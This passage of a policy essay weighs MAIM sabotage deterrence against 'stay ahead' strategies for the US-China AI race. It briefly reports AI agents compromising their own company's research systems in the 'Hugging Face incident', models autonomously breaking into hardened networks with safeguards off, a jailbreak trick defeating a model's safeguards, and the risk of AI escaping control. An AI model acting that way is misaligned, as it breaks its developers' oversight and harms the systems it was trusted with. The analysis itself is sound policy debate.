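MAD and MAIM both rely on each side remaining vulnerable. Strategists call MAD deterrence by punishment, because a state that launches a first strike suffers afterwards, and MAIM deterrence by denial, because a state that seeks dominance loses its AI project before it is complete.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and check whether MAIM has each one.

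| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line | No single step in AI development stands out |
| A state can see an attack coming | Projects may be hidden, and their power is hard to judge |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The means to retaliate survive a first strike | Nobody knows |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Cyberattacks may fail, and owners can rebuild data centres |
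| The weapons do not launch themselves | AI may escape human control |
| Both sides understand all this | Governments do not yet think in these terms |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who also works at the Center for AI Safety, reply that this is the wrong test. Under MAIM, they argue, a state disables a rival's project because it feels threatened, without waiting to be attacked, so it doesn't need a retaliatory force that can survive a first strike. They add that the target doesn't need to know who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of losing it is enough to deter.

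The reply works for retaliation but less well for attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if diplomacy fails, early acts of sabotage can serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack can't do that, because American engineers who find a training run failing for no obvious reason may blame a bug. Even if they suspect sabotage, their government won't know whose demands to consider. To send that warning, a state has to give up some of the secrecy that makes covert sabotage safe.

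### Three claims and a 25% chance

In December 2025 Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, took the argument apart. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes that the United States is ahead and China is considering sabotage (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He reduces MAIM to three claims, each of which assumes that the previous ones are true, and gives a rough probability for each:

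1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (60%).

Hendrycks and colleagues defend two conclusions that people often confuse. The first is a prediction that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The second is a recommendation that people try to get both countries to advance slowly under the threat of sabotage, which they consider the safest likely path.

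The first claim depends on whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons. James Fearon doubts that it could in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks, while the attacker can never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. In another chapter, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, says that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. China could therefore still attack even if Fearon is right.

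Mueller disputes the second claim, suggesting that China's leaders might prefer the "fast follow" strategy that some analysts attribute to them. Preventive attacks would then make little sense, while espionage would be a priority. Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage because, as Delaney notes, it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

The third claim looks plausible if China offers to limit its own AI as well, because Washington would then be accepting a bargain. It looks much weaker if China attacks American projects while expanding its own. American politicians might also refuse to be seen giving in to blackmail, even if a settlement would serve the country's interest.

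Multiplying the three figures gives Delaney's overall estimate of about 25%. He does not state the chances of the other outcomes, but the same figures imply them.

| Outcome | Implied chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but causes no serious delay | 28% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

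If China attacks effectively, there is a 40% chance that the United States will not back down. That includes cases where the Americans might avoid war and carry on in hidden or fortified facilities, but the figure is still worrying for a scheme that is supposed to bring stability. On the other hand, Delaney's second claim requires attacks that actually cause delay. It leaves out the result that Hendrycks and colleagues most want, in which the threat works and nobody attacks, so 25% may be too low. For MAIM to be more likely than not to work on his terms, the three probabilities would have to average about 79%.

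Someone who accepts the prediction may still reject the recommendation. Delaney says the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some missile strikes to get one, but someone who mainly fears nuclear war would not.

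### Whether a rival could see the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that AI progress is too hard to observe. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits and that also published his reply. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for much less than American companies were spending, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. A breakthrough might also come too fast for agencies to notice, or in any of a dozen or more laboratories. Spying that reveals a rival's progress can also steal its secrets, so the rival may treat it as hostile.

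A government could therefore overlook a real bid for dominance, or it could see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a secret project and attack. Arnold fears that each side would come to think it had to strike first because the other might be about to.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal for inspections would reduce them. They are right about the uncertainty itself, but MAIM makes mistakes more dangerous, because it encourages governments to prepare attacks and to regard them as a normal response. The plan for securing inspections is also circular, as David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks and colleagues expect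 the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspection, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish something that it can't see without inspection.

Abecassis is also unconvinced by the red line. Hendrycks proposes that states act when a rival sets thousands of AI systems to work on fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that very little time might be left by then, and that a state could approach the line by salami slicing, taking small steps that would not individually justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that in most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. No state has shut down the American power grid by cyberattack, although Washington has never specified how much damage would bring a nuclear response.

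The proposal's defenders are right that vague threats can deter. But salami slicing, in which a rival advances by steps too small to provoke a response, is harder to dismiss after the events of 2026. A Chinese official watching Claude take over most of Anthropic's coding would have seen steady progress toward the line but no obvious moment to object. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Those activities are easier to see, but banning them would give up much of the benefit of AI. It would also amount to a halt in development, which MIRI has since set out in a draft treaty.

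### Sabotage that only delays

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state, which could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training runs elsewhere. MIRI adds that developers monitor training closely and can go back to a copy saved before the damage. In a 2025 commentary, Mueller and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr argue that a state threatened with sabotage might as well continue its project, because it would lose the project by stopping just as it would if it were sabotaged.

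In the worked example with invented payoffs, racing alone is worth 70 to a state and mutual restraint is worth 60 at a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the rival can disable the project with probability m, which puts both states back at 60, racing is worth 70(1 − m) + 60m. This is more than 60 unless sabotage is certain to succeed, in which case racing is worth the same as restraint.

Sabotage deters only if it also does the racer some extra harm, k. Racing alone is then a mistake when m is greater than 10/(10 + k). Sabotage has to succeed more than 91% of the time if k is 1, more than 50% if k is 10, and more than 10% if k is 90. A threat can therefore work either because it is almost sure to succeed or because it would do great harm, but a threat of great harm is more likely to lead to war. MIRI also concludes that denial alone is too weak, so states would have to rely on punishment, which is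 more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful without stopping a state completely. If the threats apply mainly to recursion, a rival may choose a less risky way to develop AI. A rival that insists on racing will have to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research, and its refusal to negotiate will reveal its intentions. In the example, wasted data centres and security costs would count towards k, so the RAND commentary overstates its case by treating being sabotaged and giving up as equally bad. A delay can also be valuable if someone uses it. Six more months of safety research might matter a great deal, but the race would become closer if the attacker only used that time to catch up.

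### Whether the threat would start the war

The same RAND commentary warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, the bid for total dominance is coercive, and a state that threatens to disrupt it is trying to keep a balance of power.

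This may settle who would be to blame, but it doesn't make war less likely. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the threat isn't believable, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks the threat would encourage haste. A state that finished its superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it, so it would have a strong reason to rush the last stage, when caution mattered most.

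A physical strike could be mistaken for a nuclear one. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, apparently cannot carry out a strike that Americans would know was not nuclear. An American president who saw one heading for a data centre in Texas would have minutes to guess whether it carried a nuclear warhead. Cyberattacks avoid this confusion but might still provoke a nuclear response. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same policy to show that a vague threat can deter, but it also counts against their argument. If fear of nuclear retaliation has protected the American power grid, it may also protect the power supply of American data centres, and then China can't credibly threaten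 to cut it.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that leaders would consider such attacks anyway, so it is better to have rules. Root's game-theory work offers some support for this. In his simplest model, both states sabotage each other even though both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. But those states carry out the sabotage and keep racing, whereas in MAIM the threat is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary.

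### What preventive attacks have achieved

Several states have attacked a rival's unfinished weapons programme, and the results offer a partial test of the proposal. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the strike led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and much more determined weapons programme. Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted that programme in 1991, though defenders of the strike can fairly say that Iraq never got one.

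Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet is the best-known cyberattack that destroyed machinery. But according to MIRI, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

Iran was also the target of the largest recent attacks. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its main nuclear sites. The Pentagon estimated afterwards that the strikes had set the nuclear programme back by one to two years. But international inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. In September Hendrycks and Khoja cited America's campaign as an example of the preemption they had in mind. By the end of February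 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. The bombing had delayed the programme but also made it harder to monitor, which would be a serious drawback in a deterrence scheme that depends on monitoring.

None of these targets had nuclear weapons. The closest historical parallel to MAIM is probably from the early 1960s, when the Kennedy and Johnson administrations seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues rightly mention this as evidence that frightened leaders contemplate preventive attacks. But the United States didn't attack, China tested a bomb in October 1964, and the two countries have lived with each other's nuclear weapons ever since.

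In March 2026, while Iran was attacking targets around the Gulf, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another strike caused damage at a site in Bahrain, according to Amazon. The strikes disrupted online services in the region, and Amazon urged customers to move their work to data centres elsewhere. This confirms that large data centres are exposed, as Hendrycks and colleagues say. It also supports Wildeford and Delaney, because much of the work could move. However, a training run that needs tens of thousands of chips in one place would be harder to relocate than a bank's website. The strikes are also weak evidence about what China could do to data centres in Virginia.

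### What players do in wargames

Wargames can show which considerations influence people who have to make decisions, though they can't predict what governments will do. RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative has run 52 two-hour sessions across nine crisis scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the series.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario close to the one MAIM addresses. A simulated national security adviser guides the players, who advise the American president. They first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

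Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response and were ready to bypass normal government procedures to get one. Those more worried about AI safety tended to favor an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some of America's lead. Players also wanted the government to be able to check companies' technical claims quickly. The result supports Mueller's point that beliefs about AI matter more than its real abilities. But the exercise did not test whether threats of sabotage deter anyone, because all the players were advising the same government.

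Other games have let rivals act against each other. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one in which teams play technology firms and governments, including the United States and China. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the game's developers said they had grown more concerned about this over time. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both. He had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development, though he admits that his sample is small.

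Together, the games suggest that people in these roles will use sabotage fairly readily, but they offer much less support for the idea that fear of sabotage will make a rival give up.

### What cheap AI hacking does to the balance

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their proposal when a serious attack on a well-defended network still took skilled people. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The models had no human help, and the institute had hardened the network and planted no way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so.

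The test conditions favored the models. The institute switched off their safeguards, no defenders tried to stop them, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended. Breaking into a network is also easier than ruining a training run without anyone noticing. Even so, the result makes the lower rungs of MAIM's ladder look much more practical. A state with such a model could look for weaknesses in every large AI company at once, at a cost that is small for a government.

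It is less clear that this helps the state that needs to deter. Both models are American, and MAIM requires the country behind in AI to be able to stop the country ahead. If the best hacking tools come from the best AI, the country behind will have weaker ones. The leader can also use its models to find and fix flaws in its own systems first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage against power grids and water systems, where owners may leave known flaws unrepaired for years, but they accept that frequently updated software is easier to defend. An AI company can fix its own code quickly but has less influence over the power station that supplies its electricity, so the power station may remain the easier target.

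Cheap attacks also weaken MAIM by making sabotage harder to attribute. Criminals and small states could afford attacks at $168 a run if they obtained a comparable model without safeguards. A company whose training run failed would then have more suspects, and a government might retaliate against the wrong one. There might not even be a foreign attacker. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's own agents compromised parts of the company's research systems.

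These dangers give companies a strong reason to improve their security far beyond what would keep out terrorists. Under MAIM, a rival could see the added security as preparation for a bid for dominance.

### Mazarr's alternative: restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr would reverse MAIM's advice and have the United States and China make their AI projects harder to attack. Under his strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would put much more effort into finding out what AI projects elsewhere can do, and would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, it would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure and prepare the rest of society for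 attacks and accidents.

He believes this is closer to how nuclear peace worked. Under MAD, each side felt fairly safe because its weapons could survive a first strike, so it had no need to strike early. MAIM keeps both sides permanently exposed to a first strike, which he thinks reverses that logic.

Mazarr's case depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields, so that no country will ever gain a sudden and complete advantage. He expects the main danger to be a growing series of separate harms, from hostile uses of AI and from AI acting on its own. The Hugging Face incident fits this forecast. Amodei's report that AI progress has sped up drastically since the summer of 2026 fits it less well, and Mazarr concedes that a single decisive threshold could still change how leaders behave. In that case,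 a state that feared imminent defeat would have little reason to keep the promises of restraint he proposes.

The elements of Mazarr's proposal also conflict with each other. If China copies the American policy of concealing and dispersing its AI infrastructure, American intelligence agencies will learn less about China, although the second element requires them to learn more. Hidden defences may also look like preparations for a breakout. Reassurance would have to make up for this, probably through inspections, so Mazarr's proposal would need the same kind of verification as that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

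One practical advantage of the approach is that a country can begin it alone. Better security and spare capacity are useful whether superintelligence comes suddenly or slowly, and they protect against criminals and AI accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a similar approach that puts more emphasis on countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They say their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it down. Resilience can make a sudden attack less tempting, but protecting a data centre would not make an AI inside it any less dangerous if its own developers could not control it.

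## Staying ahead first and negotiating later: Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei both want the United States to be far enough ahead of China that it can slow down when AI becomes dangerous without being overtaken. They also think China will negotiate seriously only with a country it can't beat. On this view, a government can both beat its rival and keep control of its AI, because the lead gives it time to be careful. Amodei has changed his mind since 2024 about whether to slow down, but he still thinks the United States needs a lead.

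### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner begins with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

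The same lead would help with safety. Aschenbrenner writes that in the middle of an intelligence explosion, developers might need to stop for six months to make sure they could still control their systems. A country only two months ahead of its rival could not risk that, but one with a two-year lead could do it and still be well in front. He calls such a pause "cashing in" part of the lead.

He considers a safety treaty fanciful because the temptation to break it and race ahead would be too strong. He argues that the arms control of the 1980s worked because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more would have gained little. If both had disarmed completely, the first to cheat could have dominated the other. He thinks AI is like the second case, since a few months of secret work might be decisive. So he would negotiate only once the United States was clearly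 going to win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

Aschenbrenner says the United States handled nuclear weapons this way, but the history doesn't fit very well. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the two superpowers drafted together, came in 1968, when the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. It restrained countries that had no bomb. America's nuclear lead never got it a deal with the Soviet Union.

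China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that might soon be able to disarm it. Aschenbrenner recognises that a state falling behind would be tempted to attack the leader's data centres, and he hopes the offer would prevent this. But the offer has to wait until Beijing knows it has lost, and Beijing might attack before then.

### The coalition of democracies and the "entente delusion"

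In October 2024, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a gentler version, which he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, protect its own supply of chips and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior, but also share the benefits with any country that supported it. Eventually even its strongest adversaries would do better to accept this offer than to keep competing. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the advantage democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

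In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he denied that this contradicted his earlier warnings about racing. He said that if the two countries were level at every stage, both would have good economic and military reasons to keep going, and little except very strong evidence of danger would stop them.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied that same month in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* (2024). He thinks companies will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. A lead would then be worthless, because the winning country would lose control along with everyone else. Tegmark would have each government set safety standards for its own companies. They could still make useful AI tools, but not systems that nobody could control. Each government would do this to protect itself, so neither would need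 to trust the other.

In terms of the worked example with invented payoffs, Tegmark is describing a risk so high that a state should hold back whatever its rival does. Amodei answers this kind of argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the danger depends on how carefully a company trains its models, how well it can see what they are doing and whether it is willing to hold them back, so the odds are not fixed. He believes that good choices can make the risks "very small". If he is right, a lead is valuable because it provides extra time.

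The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair, though Tegmark can't prove his pessimism either. Tegmark's plan also has a practical weakness, because it needs both governments to share his view of the danger, and the Trump administration has shown little sign of doing so.

### How chip controls could keep the lead

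Amodei has consistently supported export controls on chips. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that the American controls had failed. Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls* reports his reply that DeepSeek had obtained tens of thousands of high-end chips before the rules tightened, and that China's future access to chips would determine whether the world had one AI superpower or two. A year later, the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell China its H200, an advanced AI chip. Amodei told Bloomberg, in *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

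The controls are supposed to work because companies need compute at every stage, even to test ideas for better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips will in effect have more researchers. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. It and its allies also restrict sales of the machines Chinese factories would need to make equivalent chips, especially those that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

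Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It presents two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington tightens its controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China is more willing to cooperate on safety because it is negotiating with a stronger country. In the second, Washington leaves loopholes in its controls and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic warns that companies in such a close race would skip safety tests to release products faster, and that governments would be afraid to regulate them.

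Anthropic leaves out an important third scenario, in which the controls work and China still refuses to cooperate. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with Chinese models that are often cheaper.

Its paper gives some evidence that it matters who leads. As of 2025, only three of China's 13 top AI companies had published any safety evaluation results. American government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence about misuse but much weaker evidence about loss of control, where the most alarming incident so far, the attack on Hugging Face, began at an American company.

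The paper describes three ways Chinese companies have kept up:

- **Smuggling.** American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
- **Remote access.** Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models in Southeast Asian data centres, on American chips that they could not have imported. The export rules covered the sale of a chip but not its use from another country.
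- **Distillation.** A company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the second route, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

The American lead is still well short of what Anthropic wants. In May 2026 the company said the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it called such estimates uncertain. Comparisons are harder still when companies don't release their best models publicly. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April, and it says Chinese companies are also starting to withhold their best models.

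Tighter controls might widen the gap by making Chinese companies release new models less often. Suppose a Chinese company's newest model is three months behind when it comes out. Just before its next release, the company will be nine months behind if the releases are six months apart, and 15 months behind if they are a year apart. Slower releases could therefore push the company into Anthropic's 12-to-24-month range, but only for the last few months before each release, and another Chinese company might release a better model in the meantime.

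### Amodei's turn toward slowing down

As late as January 2026, Amodei thought it was fundamentally impossible to slow AI development, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, describes his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as a change of course. Amodei now proposed to slow down in three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

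1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading AI company would give an outside team, such as METR, the same kind of access as its own employees. The team would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Banks sometimes work with government supervisors in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.
2. **Democratic coordination.** AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
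3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

The second step addresses a problem missing from Aschenbrenner's argument, which is that no single company can use America's lead to slow down for safety. If Anthropic paused for six months, it would fall behind OpenAI or Google long before China caught up with the United States. All the leading American companies would have to slow down together, and that probably requires an agreement or a law.

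In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. A report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, builds on their letter. It recommends that Washington use its existing AI talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing very rapid progress and to prepare ways of verifying them, so that the option of slowing down is ready before anyone needs it. IFP also wants Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in America, so it too favours staying ahead, but it would not wait for a decisive lead before talking to China.

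Amodei's third step is strictly limited, because he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects would overtake them (quoted and summarised in Bauschard's *The Race to What?*, 2026). He therefore wants to slow China too, and asks Washington to stop selling it powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling, remote access and distillation. He believes these measures would widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He also accepts that pacing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

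In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei outlines an American law based on five principles. Three would let outsiders see what companies are doing: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is pacing the frontier of AI. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states could mostly exceed, and that companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten controls on chips.

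Such a law has a better chance than it did in September. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that the Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders favour AI legislation. But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto such a bill.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei revealed a delay in training. But Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that he would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

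### How long a lead has to be

How long a lead a country needs depends on how it would use the time. A few months can be enough to repair software. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025, so a country with a short lead could protect many systems before a rival had an equally good hacking tool. Aschenbrenner's safety check would take six months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, which is about the lead that Anthropic hopes to have in 2028. A gap of several months, like the one Anthropic described in May, might be long enough for the software repairs and perhaps for Aschenbrenner's check, but probably not for Amodei's research.

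The rival's speed matters as much as the size of the gap. Suppose the leader normally makes one month of progress every month, and its lead over the rival is measured in months of that progress. The table shows how many months the rival would need to catch up.

| Lead | Leader stops, rival at full speed | Leader stops, rival at half speed | Leader at half speed, rival at full speed | Both at half speed |
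|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 6 | Never |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 12 | Never |
| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 24 | Never |

Amodei's rule that democracies can slow only by the length of their lead is correct if China keeps moving at full speed, but too strict if China is slower. If China could manage only half the democracies' full speed, they could slow to half speed and never be caught, however small their lead.

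Anthropic's account of China suggests that this may be partly true. If Chinese companies stay close behind by distilling American models, they will have less to copy when American progress slows, and their progress should slow too. A steady gap of a few months is therefore weak evidence of how fast China could go alone. So the United States may be able to slow down more than Amodei suggests, at least until Chinese companies catch up and have to make advances themselves.

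Recursive self-improvement could have the opposite effect. Aschenbrenner warns that China might steal an AI system that can do AI research, run it with fewer precautions and overtake the United States. China would then move faster than a cautious United States and could erase a 12-month lead in much less than 12 months. Good security is therefore essential to the strategy. AI models can now break into well-defended networks cheaply, at least in tests, which makes theft harder to rule out.

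How a country gets its lead also matters. If the United States sped up for two years to gain 12 months on China, and then spent those 12 months on safety, it would reach superintelligence no later than if it had never sped up. Amodei makes a good reply that time near the end is worth more than time at the beginning. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the day were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. Today's models are far more useful to study. Even so, speeding up now to slow down later is a gamble that the leader will recognise the right moment and actually stop. Export controls avoid this problem because they slow the rival without hurrying the leader.

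Timing is the biggest weakness in Amodei's plan. His September forecast put a dangerous swarm of AI agents only six to twelve months away, but he expects his measures to widen America's lead over three to five years. The danger could come well before the lead that is supposed to make it possible to deal with it. Politics could cause further delay. In June 2026 Amodei warned that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act.

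As Mowshowitz summarises it, his answer is that the United States already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This is convincing for ordinary safety rules. Scott Alexander estimated in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. Pacing is different because its purpose is delay, and a delay of a year or two would probably put the United States behind China unless China slowed down too.

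### Whether the lead makes China race harder

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what it is supposed to lead in. The United States could have the best model while China had more AI in its factories and better robots. A high-scoring model can't build a drone without minerals, factories and engineers. To justify the alarm, Bauschard says, someone would have to show that a particular advantage was large, lasting and usable against the other side's defences.

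Anthropic has a partial answer. It agrees that model quality is not everything, and accepts that China could get ahead by deploying slightly weaker models faster. As an example of a dangerous gap, it says that if a Chinese company had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to find weaknesses in American infrastructure before American companies could repair them. This shows why a lead of a few months can matter in cybersecurity, but not that such a lead would bring military domination, which Amodei also fears.

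Bauschard finds a deeper inconsistency in the September essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but treats it as a weapon the Chinese government can reliably control when he writes about China. Both could be true, since a state might control its AI long enough to win a war and lose control later. But if loss of control is likely, a Chinese lead would also endanger China, which would give Beijing its own reasons to slow down.

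Bauschard worries most that China would see a growing American lead as a sign that its time to act was running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. The model by Roussel and colleagues suggests a milder version of the problem, in which a larger American lead would make a pause less attractive to Beijing.

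The early Chinese reaction was hostile. An editorial in Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper also quoted Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who said Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese competition. According to Global Times, China's commerce ministry had accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony in AI" a few days before the essay, in response to American accusations of distillation, though *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) took the ministry's accusation as a reply to Amodei.

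These are only words, and a state newspaper would probably have criticised the essay anyway. Anthropic points out that Beijing was spending heavily on its own chip industry before the export controls began, so the controls can't have started that effort. They could still have made it more urgent, but it is hard to tell how much, because China was always likely to want its own chips.

Mowshowitz sees the same problem inside the United States. Anthropic says it has to be near the front to persuade other companies to adopt better safety practices, but staying there also pushes them to go faster. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, though he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

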